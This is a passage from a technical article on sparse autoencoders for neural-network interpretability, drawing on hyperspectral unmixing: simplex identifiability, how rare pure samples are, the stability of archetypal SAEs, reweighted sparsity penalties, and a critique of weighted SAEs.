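Real images often have no pure pixel for some materials. Minimum-volume methods look for the smallest simplex that contains all the data and take its corners as the materials. The corners don't have to be data points, so these methods can find a material that never appears alone.

Lin, Ma and colleagues (2014), in *Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing*, work out when the smallest simplex that contains the data correctly identifies the materials. With two materials, the simplex is a line segment, and the shortest segment that contains the data ends at the purest pixels. The method therefore finds both materials only if each has a pure pixel, so it fails in the example where pixels range from 20% to 80% soil.

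With three materials it can do better. Suppose that for every ordered pair of materials there is a pixel with a share α of the first and 1 − α of the second, where α is more than a half, and that no pixel is purer than this. These six pixels lie on the sides of the true triangle, two on each side. An upside-down triangle also contains them, and a short calculation shows that its area is (3α − 1)² times that of the true one:

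| Largest share α | Area of the upside-down triangle, relative to the true one |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.96 |
| 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.64 |

At α = 0.6, a minimum-volume method would therefore reject the true triangle. Lin and colleagues prove that the true triangle is the unique smallest one whenever α is above 2/3. With N materials, the relative volume of the inverted simplex is (Nα − 1) to the power N − 1, which is greater than 1 when α is above 2/N. For four or more materials, any α above 1/2 therefore makes the inverted simplex larger than the true one, and Lin and colleagues prove that no other simplex is smaller either. Their proof requires the data to include a suitable pixel for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of materials.

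They also prove a general lower limit on purity. They measure a pixel's purity by the length of its vector of shares, which is 1 for a pure pixel and 1/√N for an even mixture of all N materials. With three or more materials, minimum-volume fitting can identify them only if some pixel's purity exceeds 1/√(N − 1), the purity of an even mixture of N − 1 materials. If no pixel exceeds this limit, the data fit inside the largest ball that the simplex can hold, and rotating the simplex around that ball gives other simplexes of the same volume that also contain the data.

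These results assume noiseless data and linearly independent spectra. Finding the smallest simplex is NP-hard in general, although Lin and colleagues report that existing algorithms often come close in practice. Rasti and colleagues note that the method needs enough pixels on the faces of the simplex and fails on highly mixed scenes. A pixel on a face has a zero share of at least one material, so this requirement is a mild form of sparsity. Activations seem well suited to the method in this respect, but they lack the other property that the geometry depends on.

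### Activations whose strengths don't sum to one

Cui and colleagues used three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) to show that an SAE with a perfect dictionary can return the wrong code. If the features' strengths always summed to one, the activations would fill a triangle with these directions as its corners, and the pure-pixel argument would apply.

Requiring the strengths to sum to one would also determine the code. In their example, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), so the first feature must have strength 0.5. The other two must differ by 0.2 and add up to 0.5, so they are 0.35 and 0.15. The true strengths were 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, which sum to 2.3. Anyone who knew this total could recover them in the same way, but it can't be worked out from the activation alone.

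Without a fixed total, the activations fill the whole half-plane where the first coordinate is zero or positive, which has a straight edge and no corners. The direction (1, 0) runs through its interior, and replacing it with (1, 5) would give the same set of possible activations.

Pure samples, the equivalent of pure pixels, don't solve this problem. Suppose each of the three features is either absent or present with strength 1, independently of the others. Samples with only the first feature are at (1, 0), and samples with the first feature and one of the other two are at (1, 1) or (1, −1). The data cloud is a rectangle with corners at (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the pure samples of the first feature are in the middle of one side. A corner-finding method would return two merged features, at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and miss the first feature even though the data contain many pure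 samples of it.

Unmixing algorithms can handle varying totals by rescaling. Gillis and Vavasis divide each spectrum by the sum of its entries, which also corrects for shadows. This works because brightness is never negative, so a stronger mixture always has a larger sum. Rescaling activations this way would require a direction along which every feature has a positive component, so that an activation's component along it could serve as the total. No such direction exists if two features are opposite, such as (0, 1) and (0, −1), and one is very unlikely to exist for a large number of unrelated features. For 200 random feature directions in 20 dimensions, the size of Cui and colleagues' simulation, Wendel's theorem puts the chance at about 2 × 10⁻³⁴. When random features have no such direction, their possible mixtures fill the entire space.

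Under superposition, even a fixed total could make every code unique for at most d + 1 features, because it adds only one equation to the d equations that a d-dimensional activation provides. In a plane, that is enough for three features but not for four. If the four directions are up, down, left and right, the activation (0, 0) could be half up and half down, or half left and half right.

### How many samples are pure?

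The theorem by Cui and colleagues needs nearly all nonempty samples to contain a single feature, whereas the pure-pixel assumption needs one such sample per feature. These are very different requirements. Take 200 features that are each present in 1% of samples, independently, so that two are present on average. The following table applies three conditions to 10,000 samples:

| Condition | Expected in 10,000 samples | Met? |
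|---|---|---|
| Almost every nonempty sample is pure | 31% are pure | No |
| Every feature has a pure sample | 13.5 per feature | Almost certainly |
| Every ordered pair of features has a sample with only those two, the first being stronger | 0.07 per pair | No |

The chance that at least one of the 200 features lacks a pure sample is about 0.03%. Having the pairs in the last row is one way to guarantee that minimum-volume fitting works without pure samples. But when features are this rare, each ordered pair appears on average once in about 150,000 samples, so this condition, though intended for data without pure samples, is harder to meet than the pure-pixel assumption.

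Pure samples quickly become rarer as more features become active. If m rare, independent features are present on average, a sample that contains a given feature is pure with probability about e⁻ᵐ. This is 14% for m = 2 and 2 in a billion for m = 20. At m = 20, a feature present in one of every 1,000 activations would have one pure sample in about 500 billion activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's proxy suggested an L0 of about 200 for two small language models, and e⁻²⁰⁰ is around 10⁻⁸⁷. If that estimate is anywhere near right and features are roughly independent, strictly pure samples don't exist.

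Near-pure samples might still be common if one feature is much stronger than the rest in many activations. No one seems to have directly measured how common they are in language models, and doing so would be hard without a list of the model's features.

Hierarchical features can't have pure samples at any L0. In the cat-and-dog example, "dog" never occurs without "animal", and the activations are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Apart from the origin, the corners are the cat at (1, 0) and the dog at (1, 1), so successive projection would return (1, 1) and (1, 0), which are the directions in the absorbed dictionary. Corner-finding and the sparsity penalty make the same mistake here, for related reasons. Both treat "dog" and the "animal" feature that always accompanies it as a single component.

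The closest evidence on real activations comes from vision. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) starts from the fact that a transformer's attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to one, so each head's output follows the rules of the mixing model. The outputs of several heads are then added together, and the paper hypothesises that activations in DINO, a vision model, are sums of several such averages. For an image patch that shows a rabbit, one average might represent the kind of animal, another its position in the image and a third its depth.

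If this is right, no activation is pure, because every patch has a category, a position and a depth. The corners of the data cloud would also be combinations of components. For example, if three groups of ten components occupy separate dimensions, the cloud has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 corners, each a combination such as "rabbit, left, foreground" rather than one of the 30 components. An unmixing method would first have to separate the groups.

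### Archetypal SAEs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, apply a weaker version of this geometry to SAEs. They wanted SAEs trained from different random seeds to learn more similar dictionaries. Their method requires every atom to be a weighted average of activations:

D = WA

Here the rows of A are activations, the rows of D are atoms, and each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to one. Every atom therefore lies in the convex hull of the activations, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The name comes from archetypal analysis, an older statistical method that describes data as mixtures of extreme examples.

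Using hundreds of millions of activations as A would take too much compute, so Fel and colleagues instead use 32,000 centroids, computed by k-means, which groups similar activations and averages each group. The centroids stay fixed while training adjusts W. A relaxed version adds a correction of length at most δ to each atom, so atoms can move slightly outside the hull of the centroids.

The constraint keeps atoms inside the data cloud but, unlike corner-finding, doesn't push them towards its corners. Averaging the activations into centroids also cuts the corners off. Minimum-volume methods instead allow components outside the cloud, which is where they must be if there are no pure samples. In the cat-and-dog example, every average of the activations points within 45 degrees of the animal direction. A strict archetypal SAE therefore can't learn the true dog direction, (0, 1), but it can learn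 the absorbed dictionary.

Centring the data, by subtracting the average activation, largely removes this restriction. The origin then lies inside the cloud, so if the centroids span the space, a short enough atom can point in any direction. A TopK SAE can compensate for short atoms with larger latent values, without penalty.

#### Results on vision models

Fel and colleagues measured stability on DINOv2 as the average cosine similarity between matched atoms from different runs. The relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.93 and a TopK SAE scored 0.54, though they explained almost the same share of the variance (89.3% and 89.5%, respectively).

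They also tested whether atoms matched directions that a model is known to use. An image classifier's last layer has one weight vector per class, and they looked for the atom most similar to each. With 32,000 atoms and δ = 1, the average similarity was 0.56 for ConvNeXt, compared with 0.17 for TopK, and 0.62 for ResNet, compared with 0.31. The advantage depended on dictionary size. With 512 atoms, the same version scored 0.12 on ConvNeXt, below TopK's 0.17.

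In another test, they made collages of four objects from a set of 9 to 20, such as different gems, and trained SAEs with exactly one latent per object. They then measured how accurately the best latent for each object indicated whether that object was in the image. Archetypal SAEs scored between 0.95 and 0.96 across four vision models, and TopK SAEs between 0.81 and 0.83. With 20 objects, a latent that always indicated "absent" would already score 0.80, so the gap is larger than it looks. But pure samples can't explain the improvement, since every image contained four objects. The test also had no superposition, because there were at most 20 objects and the activations have hundreds of dimensions.

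The paper offers a theorem as support for the stability of archetypal dictionaries, but it says little about the problem. If two datasets differ by at most ε, the theorem limits the difference between their dictionaries to

√k·ε + 2√k·‖A‖

where k is the number of atoms and ‖A‖ is the size of the smaller dataset (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). When the datasets are identical, ε is zero but the second term remains. Any two dictionaries with k atoms of length one differ by at most 2√k, so for realistic data the bound is weaker than one that ordinary SAEs satisfy automatically.

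Research on unmixing also gives reason to doubt that such constraints are enough to produce stable results. Książek, Głomb and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Autoencoder Training Performance for Hyperspectral Unmixing with Network Reinitialisation*, trained 100,000 autoencoders on two standard images with three and four materials, using codes that were non-negative and summed to one. They repeated training 50 times from each set of initial weights and found that some starting points consistently led to worse solutions. This happened with different architectures, losses and initialisation methods. The starting point mattered even with at most four materials and the correct constraints, so it could easily matter with thousands of atoms.

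### Stability from a shared starting point

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traces the stability of archetypal SAEs to their initialisation. In the published implementation, W starts as the identity matrix, so every atom starts at a centroid. Runs that use the same centroids therefore begin with identical dictionaries, while the TopK SAEs in the comparison began with different random ones.

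To separate the two effects, Brzozowski and Chung started an ordinary TopK SAE from the same centroids but did not constrain its atoms. They used DINOv2 activations from images of rabbits, as in the public demonstration of archetypal SAEs, and activations from a middle layer of Pythia-160M. The distance below is one minus the average cosine similarity of matched atoms, so lower values mean more similar dictionaries.

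| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57% | 0.200 | 94% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54% | 0.170 | 76% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 57% | 0.112 | 91% |

Starting from shared centroids made the TopK SAE more stable than the archetypal SAE on both models, and the TopK SAE also reconstructed the activations better. So stability didn't require the constraint, and with a shared start the constraint made the dictionaries less similar. Switching off the constraint in the archetypal SAE gave the same numbers as the last row, but this doesn't independently confirm the result, because the two SAEs then perform identical computations.

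Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end of training, from stabilisation, where runs that start far apart move closer together. They tested stabilisation on Pythia-160M by giving archetypal SAEs random starting dictionaries while keeping the centroids fixed. Over 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance from each atom to the nearest atom in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. It fell to 0.17 for unconstrained TopK SAEs with random starts, so the archetypal runs converged, but more slowly.

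Brzozowski and Chung attribute the lower reconstruction quality to the smaller set of dictionaries that the constraint allows. But they centred the activations, which makes every direction available if the centroids span the space. Slow or incomplete training of W seems a more likely cause, and it would also fit the slower convergence.

Brzozowski and Chung centred the data because cosine similarity can be misleading otherwise. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but if the average activation is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Centring reduced the average similarity between different centroids from 0.36 for Pythia-160M and 0.30 for DINOv2 to nearly zero for both. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their data, which includes centring, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public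 notebook or library. Similarity between uncentred atoms could have inflated the published stability scores, though a baseline of 0.30 is far too low to explain a score of 0.93.

The experiments used only one class of images, one layer of one language model and the default settings of the original code, and they tested random starting dictionaries only on the language model. The constraint might do more with other settings or longer training. Still, the comparison with a shared start directly addresses the original claim, and it shows that high agreement between archetypal SAEs is not evidence that they learned the same features from the data.

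Agreement between runs with independent starts remains informative. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 with SAEs trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Many features recurred across seeds for the trained model, but few did for the random one. Features that don't recur can still receive plausible explanations. A shared starting dictionary would probably raise agreement for both models and make the difference between them harder to see.

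Sharing centroids can still help someone who wants comparable dictionaries from several runs, and being able to trace archetypal atoms to groups of real inputs is a practical advantage. The results on classifier directions and collages don't depend on agreement between runs, so the ablation doesn't refute them, but the shared centroids may explain them too. Centroids of similar images probably lie close to class averages, which would help any SAE that starts from them match a classifier's directions. Brzozowski and Chung did not repeat the classifier and collage tests with a TopK SAE that starts from the same centroids.

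## Reweighting the sparsity penalty and the reconstruction error

Reweighting changes how much each part of the loss counts, whereas archetypal SAEs keep the loss unchanged and restrict the dictionary. Two unrelated methods go by this name. Reweighted L1, which comes from signal processing, gives each latent its own sparsity penalty, so that large values are penalized less per unit than small ones. The weighted SAE of Cui and colleagues counts reconstruction errors more in some entries of the activation than in others.

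### L1 shrinkage

Suppose an activation contains one feature at strength a, and the dictionary has the correct atom, with length one. If the latent has value z, the loss with an L1 penalty is

(a − z)² + λz

This loss is lowest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. The penalty therefore lowers every value that stays above zero by the same amount. With λ = 0.1, a strength of 10 becomes 9.95 and a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.05, half the correct value. The amount also depends on which other latents are active. In the clock-face example, both active latents lost 0.1 instead of 0.05. Their atoms point partly in opposite directions, so lowering both latents together changes the reconstruction less.

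Gao and colleagues credit Tibshirani (1996) with first describing how an L1 penalty shrinks values toward zero, and Wright and Sharkey (2024) with pointing out this effect in SAEs. TopK and JumpReLU avoid the shrinkage by not penalizing activation magnitude, while reweighted L1 still penalizes magnitude but adjusts the penalty.

### Reweighted L1 and the logarithmic penalty

Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2007), in *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization*, start from the difference between L1 and L0. L0 charges the same for every nonzero value, while L1 charges more for larger ones. If each value had a weight equal to one divided by its true size, the weighted L1 penalty would simply count the nonzero values. Nobody knows the true sizes in advance, so the algorithm estimates them in rounds:

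- Set every weight to 1.
- Find the code with the lowest weighted L1 penalty that reproduces the data.
- Set each weight to w = 1/(|z| + ε), where z is the value just found and ε is a small positive number, and repeat from the previous step.

The constant ε keeps the weights finite, so that a value of zero in one round can become nonzero in the next. In the one-feature loss above, a weight of w changes the shrinkage from λ/2 to λw/2. These are the results with λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1:

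| True strength | Plain L1 | Reweighted L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.95 | 9.995 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |

Reweighting almost eliminates shrinkage of the strongest value and removes the weakest value. Removing the weakest value helps if it was interference but hurts if it was a faint but real feature.

The rounds of reweighting in effect minimise a different penalty, the sum of log(|z| + ε) over all latents. Each term's slope in |z| is 1/(|z| + ε), which is the weight. Because the logarithm curves downwards, it never rises above its tangent, so a code that lowers the weighted L1 penalty also lowers the logarithmic one. The logarithmic penalty is more like L0 than L1 is, because it is steepest near zero and flattens out for large values. It approaches L0 as ε shrinks, but a very small ε also makes the algorithm more likely to stop at a bad local minimum. Candès and colleagues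 recommend an ε slightly below the size of the nonzero values they expect.

In one demonstration, they tried to recover a signal with 512 entries, 130 of them nonzero, from 256 measurements. Plain L1 missed 15 of the nonzero entries and returned 141 zeros as nonzero. Two rounds of reweighting recovered the signal perfectly. In repeated trials with 100 measurements, plain L1 needed about four measurements per nonzero entry and reweighted L1 needed about three.

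That improvement depended on the nonzero values having different sizes. When all of them were 1 or −1, reweighting helped very little. The likely reason is that large values are easy to identify in the first round, and lowering their weights then makes the rest easier to find. Features that are simply on or off, like "animal" and "dog" in the earlier examples, have no larger values to identify first.

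### When reweighting locks in an error

Candès and colleagues illustrate weighted L1 with three unknowns and two measurements. The matrix A has rows (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), and the true code is (0, 1, 0), so the data are (1, 1). The codes that reproduce the data exactly are all of the form

(t, 1 − 3t, t)

For t between 0 and 1/3, the code (t, 1 − 3t, t) has an L1 penalty of 2t + (1 − 3t) = 1 − t. This falls as t rises, so minimizing the plain L1 penalty gives (1/3, 0, 1/3), which has two nonzero values and omits the only one in the true code, (0, 1, 0). With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the penalty rises with t instead if w₂ < (w₁ + w₃)/3, and minimizing it gives the true code.

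| Weights | Penalty on the true code | Penalty on (1/3, 0, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| (3, 1, 3) | 1 | 2 |
| Column lengths (2.24, 1.41, 2.24) | 1.41 | 1.49 |
| From the plain L1 answer, with ε = 0.1: (2.31, 10, 2.31) | 10 | 1.54 |

The hypothetical weights (3, 1, 3) were chosen with knowledge of the answer, but weights based on column length can be computed without it. Plain L1 fails here because the true column, (1, 1), is shorter than the other two, so its value must be larger to produce the same data. Weighting each value by the length of its column removes this disadvantage.

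In the last row of the table, the algorithm runs as described, starting with equal weights. The first round returns the wrong code, and the missing value then gets the largest weight, so the second round returns the same wrong code. No choice of ε prevents this, because the weights would have to satisfy 1/ε < 2/(1 + 3ε), which requires 1 + 3ε < 2ε.

The logarithmic penalty has the right minimum. With ε = 0.1, the sum of log(1 + |z|/ε) is 2.40 for the true code and 2.93 for the wrong one, and the true code has the lower sum for any ε below 1/3. In the terms used earlier for SAEs, the failure to find the true code is a failure of optimisation, not an objective mismatch. Using the column lengths as the starting weights avoids it. Candès and colleagues note that the algorithm can't be expected to always find the global minimum and that the starting point matters, although starting from the plain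 L1 solution usually worked well in their experiments.

### Reweighted penalties in unmixing

Researchers who unmix hyperspectral images often have a library of known spectra and only need to work out which materials each pixel contains, which is sparse coding with a fixed dictionary. *Alternating Direction Algorithms for Constrained Sparse Regression* (Bioucas-Dias and Figueiredo, 2010) poses the problem so that each material's share of a pixel can't be negative and the shares must sum to one. An L1 penalty is then useless, because every valid code has an L1 norm of 1. Rasti and colleagues report that researchers usually drop the sum-to-one rule for this reason. A logarithmic penalty would still favor sparse codes under the rule. With ε = 0.1, the penalty is 2.40 for a pure pixel and 3.58 for an even mixture of two materials.

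Giampouras, Themelis and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneously sparse and low-rank abundance matrix estimation for hyperspectral image unmixing*, drop the rule and apply reweighted L1 to small windows of neighbouring pixels. They add a second reweighted penalty that favours codes in which the pixels of a window are mixtures of the same few combinations of materials. In a simulation with 50 materials and windows of nine pixels, they compared updating the weights in every round, fixing them after an initial estimate, and using no weights. Updating gave by far the lowest error in the estimated shares. But the experiment switched both kinds of weights on and off together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the sparsity penalty. They also have no proof that the updated version converges, though it did so reliably in their tests.

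Other unmixing methods use information from neighbouring pixels. In one that Rasti and colleagues describe, the penalty weight on a material in a pixel depends on the material's current share of that pixel and its total share across the neighbourhood. A material that hardly appears nearby is penalized heavily throughout the neighbourhood, so noise in a single pixel is less likely to add it to the estimate.

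Rasti and colleagues compared six library-based methods, including this one, with other approaches on simulated images. The library-based methods did best when the spectrum of each material varied from place to place, but most of them did very poorly on an image without pure pixels. That image also came with a larger library, which may have contributed to the poor results. The main weakness of library-based methods is that the spectra in a library are so similar. Even after pruning, one of the libraries contained spectra only 4.44 degrees apart, which is a cosine similarity of 0.997. At that level of coherence, the test from the section on recovery guarantees a unique code only for pixels with one material.

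### What reweighting the penalty would do in an SAE

SAEs already use the simplest version, a penalty described by Rajamanoharan and colleagues that multiplies each latent's value by the length of its atom before summing. With this penalty, the atoms' lengths don't need to be fixed at one to prevent rescaling, though fixing them has the same effect on the choice of code.

Either version prevents the error in the three-variable example. If all atoms have length one and an activation consists of a single feature at strength 1, any other combination of atoms that produces it has an L1 of at least 1, because the length of a sum can't exceed the sum of the lengths. This guarantee doesn't extend to activations with two active features. In the animal-and-dog example, the absorbed dictionary still has a lower L1 even though all the atoms have length one.

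Weights that depend on a latent's current value would be easy to add, since replacing z with log(z + ε) in the sparsity penalty gives the same gradient as reweighted L1 with the weights updated at every step. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) derives a similar penalty from probability theory. It obtains the L1 loss by assuming that the total strength of all latents follows an exponential distribution and that every way of dividing this total among them is equally likely. Assuming instead that a few latents usually account for most of the total adds a term proportional to the logarithm of each latent's share. This term has no equivalent of ε, so it falls without limit as a share approaches zero, and a practical version would need a safeguard.

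A logarithmic penalty would reduce shrinkage, but it would favor absorption more strongly. The table below uses the earlier frequencies, with "animal" alone on 30% of inputs and both features on 10%. The logarithmic penalty has ε = 0.1 and is scaled so that the penalty is 1 for a latent with value 1.

| Penalty | True dictionary | Absorbed dictionary | Advantage of absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
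| Logarithmic | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| L0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

For the absorbed dictionary's dog latent, the L1 penalty is the latent's full value of 1.41, the logarithmic penalty is 1.13, and the L0 penalty is 1. The closer a penalty is to a count of active latents, the more it favors a dictionary that merges features to use one fewer latent. Candès and colleagues had a fixed matrix, so a better approximation to L0 could only improve the code. Because an SAE also learns its dictionary, its sparsest solution may be the wrong one.

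L1's penalty on magnitude can even be useful. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few entries of the activation take enormous values on certain tokens, so most of the variance lies along a single direction. A TopK SAE can represent this direction with one latent, or with several that point partly along it and whose components in other directions cancel. For example, the vector (1, 0) is also 0.71 times (0.71, 0.71) plus 0.71 times (0.71, −0.71). If k is large enough to include both latents, the TopK loss is the same for either code, but the L1 norm is 1 for the first and 1.41 for the second, so an L1 penalty favors the single latent.

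Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Among the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the model's predictions, the share with a close match in a separate training run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. The penalty made many more latents point weakly along the dominant direction, rather than gathering it into one latent, but these were largely the same latents in every run. The greater agreement shows that without a penalty on activation magnitude, the latents an SAE learns can vary between runs when L1 would have made them more consistent, though it doesn't establish that these latents are true features.

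### The weighted SAE

Cui and colleagues propose their method for features that are not rare enough for their recovery theorems. They keep the notation x for the true strengths, W_p for the matrix of feature directions and x_p = W_p x for the activation. The weighted SAE minimises the average of

‖Γ(x_p − x̂_p)‖²

where x̂_p is the reconstruction and Γ is a diagonal matrix with one positive weight γᵢ for each entry of the activation. An error in entry i counts γᵢ² times as much as it would in the ordinary loss.

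Their argument compares this loss with the one they would like to minimise, the squared error on the true strengths. Let e = x − x_m be the difference between the true strengths and the SAE's code. For an SAE that uses the true feature directions, the activation error is W_p e, so the three losses are the averages of:

- ‖W_p e‖² for the ordinary SAE
- ‖ΓW_p e‖² for the weighted SAE
- ‖e‖² for the true strengths

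The two gap theorems subtract the last of these from each of the others. The gap is the average of eᵀ(W_pᵀW_p − I)e without weights and of eᵀ(W_pᵀΓ²W_p − I)e with them, where I is the identity matrix. Cui and colleagues point out that W_p is fixed because it belongs to the language model, but Γ can be chosen. To narrow the gap, they propose weights near 1 for entries that carry one feature and smaller weights for entries where many features interfere.

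#### Errors that no weights can penalise

The theorems are correct, but they don't support the method. In the three-feature example, where an SAE with a perfect dictionary returns the wrong code, the error is e = (0, 0.8, 0.8). The last two features point in opposite directions, so W_p e = 0. The weighted loss is therefore zero and the gap stays at −1.28 for every Γ.

This happens whenever there are more features than dimensions, because many different errors then leave the activation unchanged. In Cui and colleagues' simulation, with 200 features in 20 dimensions, the errors with W_p e = 0 form a space of at least 180 dimensions. The distance between W_pᵀΓ²W_p and the identity, measured as the sum of the squared entries of their difference, is 200 when all weights are zero, and no weights can bring it below 180. The same limit applies to a more general Γ with off-diagonal entries, which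 the paper suggests as an extension.

A narrower gap also doesn't mean a better SAE. Suppose the average error is 0.5 on the activations and 2 on the true strengths. Doubling every weight multiplies the activation loss by four and closes the gap, but the same SAE still minimises the loss. The theorems describe the losses of one fixed SAE and don't address which SAE has the lowest loss, which is what matters for training.

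Reweighting the reconstruction error also doesn't help where perfect reconstruction is possible. The earlier SAE built from coordinate axes has zero error with any weights, even though it recovers none of the features.

#### Where weights can help

Weights can change the best solution only if the SAE can't reconstruct its inputs perfectly, for instance because it has too few latents or k is too small. SAEs for language models can't, so the method could still work for reasons other than those in the theorems.

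In a simple example of feature hedging, with the animal-and-dog frequencies and only one latent, squared error is lowest when the latent tilts about 17 degrees away from "animal" towards "dog". The variance is 0.24 for the animal entry and 0.09 for the dog entry. Weighting each entry's squared error by its variance, as Cui and colleagues suggest, makes errors in the dog entry count much less and reduces the best tilt to about 8 degrees.

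But this works only because each entry of the activation is a feature. Suppose the model stores the same two features in the same relative positions, but with the coordinate axes rotated by 45 degrees, so that one entry measures the sum of the features and the other their difference. The variances are then 0.225 and 0.105, and the weighted loss penalizes errors in the sum most heavily.

| Weights | Best tilt of the latent |
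|---|---|
| None | 17° |
| Variances, with axes along the features | 8° |
| Variances, with axes rotated by 45° | 27° |

The unweighted squared error doesn't depend on the choice of axes, so it gives a tilt of 17 degrees in both cases. With weights, the rotation alone determines whether the method reduces hedging or makes it worse. Individual entries usually don't represent one thing, so weighting them requires a separate reason to think that they line up with features.

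### High variance as a sign of a single feature

Cui and colleagues can't observe how many features an entry carries, so they set γᵢ = sᵢ^α, where sᵢ is a variance and the user chooses α. They treat high variance as a sign that an entry or latent represents a single feature.

The opposite is true for entries of the activation if, as the paper's theory assumes, all features are independent and have the same distribution. Each feature that an entry carries then adds to its variance. In the three-feature example, the first entry carries one feature and the second carries two, so the second has twice the variance. With α = 1, its squared error counts four times as much, although the paper's principle is to give such entries less weight. That principle comes from a formula with a separate weight for each feature, whereas Γ has only one weight for each entry. In the example, Γ has two weights for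 three features, so the two opposite features have to share one.

The paper is also inconsistent about which variance it uses. In the simulation, sᵢ is the variance of entry i of the activation over the inputs. For Pythia-160M, the text defines sᵢ as the variance of SAE latent i, but still indexes the weights by entries of the activation. The paper doesn't explain how the variances of 24,576 latents become weights for 768 entries. The code could show which variance was used, but the published description is not enough to reproduce the method.

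The rationale for latents is that a neuron with a single meaning fires rarely and varies a lot, but variance doesn't reliably measure this combination. A latent that is either 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.09 if it fires on 10% of inputs and about 0.01 if it fires on 1%, so among latents that fire with equal strength, the rule favours those that fire more often.

If the Pythia weights did come from the inputs, massive activations would probably dominate them. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounts for 93.4% of the variance in the middle layer of Pythia-160M. Massive activations are concentrated in a few entries, and with α = 1, an entry with 100 times the variance of another has 10,000 times the weight on its squared error. The SAE would then learn mostly to reproduce those few entries, unless Cui and colleagues rescaled the activations first. Rescaling every entry to the same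 variance would have made all the weights equal.

### Results for the weighted SAE

In the simulation, the weighted SAE had a lower error on the true strengths than the ordinary one when features were common, while the error on the activations was about the same. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula compares latent 1 with feature 1, latent 2 with feature 2 and so on, but training puts latents in no particular order, and the paper describes no step that matches them to features. Without matching, an SAE can lower this error just by getting the overall level of its latents right. For example, if each feature is absent half the time and otherwise has a strength between 0 and 1, guessing the average strength for every feature gives a squared error of 0.10 per feature, compared with 0.17 for guessing zero. The same experiment also uses high variance as a measure of success,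 which assumes the connection it should be testing.

Cui and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M. They used an automated interpretability score, which the main text reports as the percentage of correct predictions about whether a latent fires, based on a description of that latent.

| Layer | Ordinary SAE | Weighted, α = 0.5 | Weighted, α = 1 | Gain at α = 1 |
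|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 77.2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 77.6 | 78.9 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 76.4 | 81.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 84.6 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 78.5 | 79.3 | 83.9 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 79.5 | 79.6 | 83.3 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 79.3 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 77.8 | 77.4 | 79.6 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 74.6 | 78.6 | 81.5 | 6.9 |
| 9 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 77.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 71.6 | 76.1 | 72.4 | 0.8 |
| 11 | 72.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 1.0 |
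| Mean | 76.1 | 77.5 | 79.8 | 3.8 |

The score rose in every layer at α = 1, which would be unlikely if the weights had no effect. The size of the effect is less certain, because the paper gives only one score per layer and doesn't report variation between training runs. In layers 9 and 10, the smaller α gave a higher score. A second version of TopK, which picks one latent from each of k groups, gained between 1.9 and 2.7 points in the last three layers. Cui and colleagues also report improvements on Llama-3-8B.

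The vision experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on 100 classes of images with a method designed to give some of its output entries a single meaning. Its axes plausibly line up with features, so weighting individual entries makes more sense here than in a language model. Cui and colleagues weighted each entry by its semantic consistency, the share of its most activating images that belong to the same class. The weighted SAE's latents then had higher semantic consistency. This result is partly circular, since class labels determined both the weights and the score. But weighting by variance, which doesn't use labels, also improved the score, and the improvement held for α from 0.5 to 2.5.

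#### What might explain the gains

The gap theorems can't explain these results, for the reasons above. In the vision model, reduced hedging is a plausible explanation. The weights emphasize the entries that matter most, so the SAE's latents may mix in less of the others. In Pythia-160M, an SAE that concentrates on a few high-variance entries has a simpler task, and its latents may be easier to describe because they represent less of the activation.

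The scoring procedure may also raise the score. The protocol in the paper's appendix skips any latent that varies on fewer than 20 of 50,000 text fragments, so if weighting makes more latents inactive, the average covers a smaller and possibly easier selection. However, the appendix describes the score as a correlation between predicted and actual activations, not as an accuracy, so it isn't clear that this protocol applies to the table. A higher score means that people or models can describe the latents better, but SAEs trained on models with random weights can also score well, so a higher score is not evidence that the latents match features of the model.

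Two controls would narrow down the source of the gains. One is to assign the same set of weights to entries at random. The other is to rotate the activations before computing the variances. If the gains remained under either control, they could not come from identifying entries that carry a single feature.

#### Giving high-variance directions less weight

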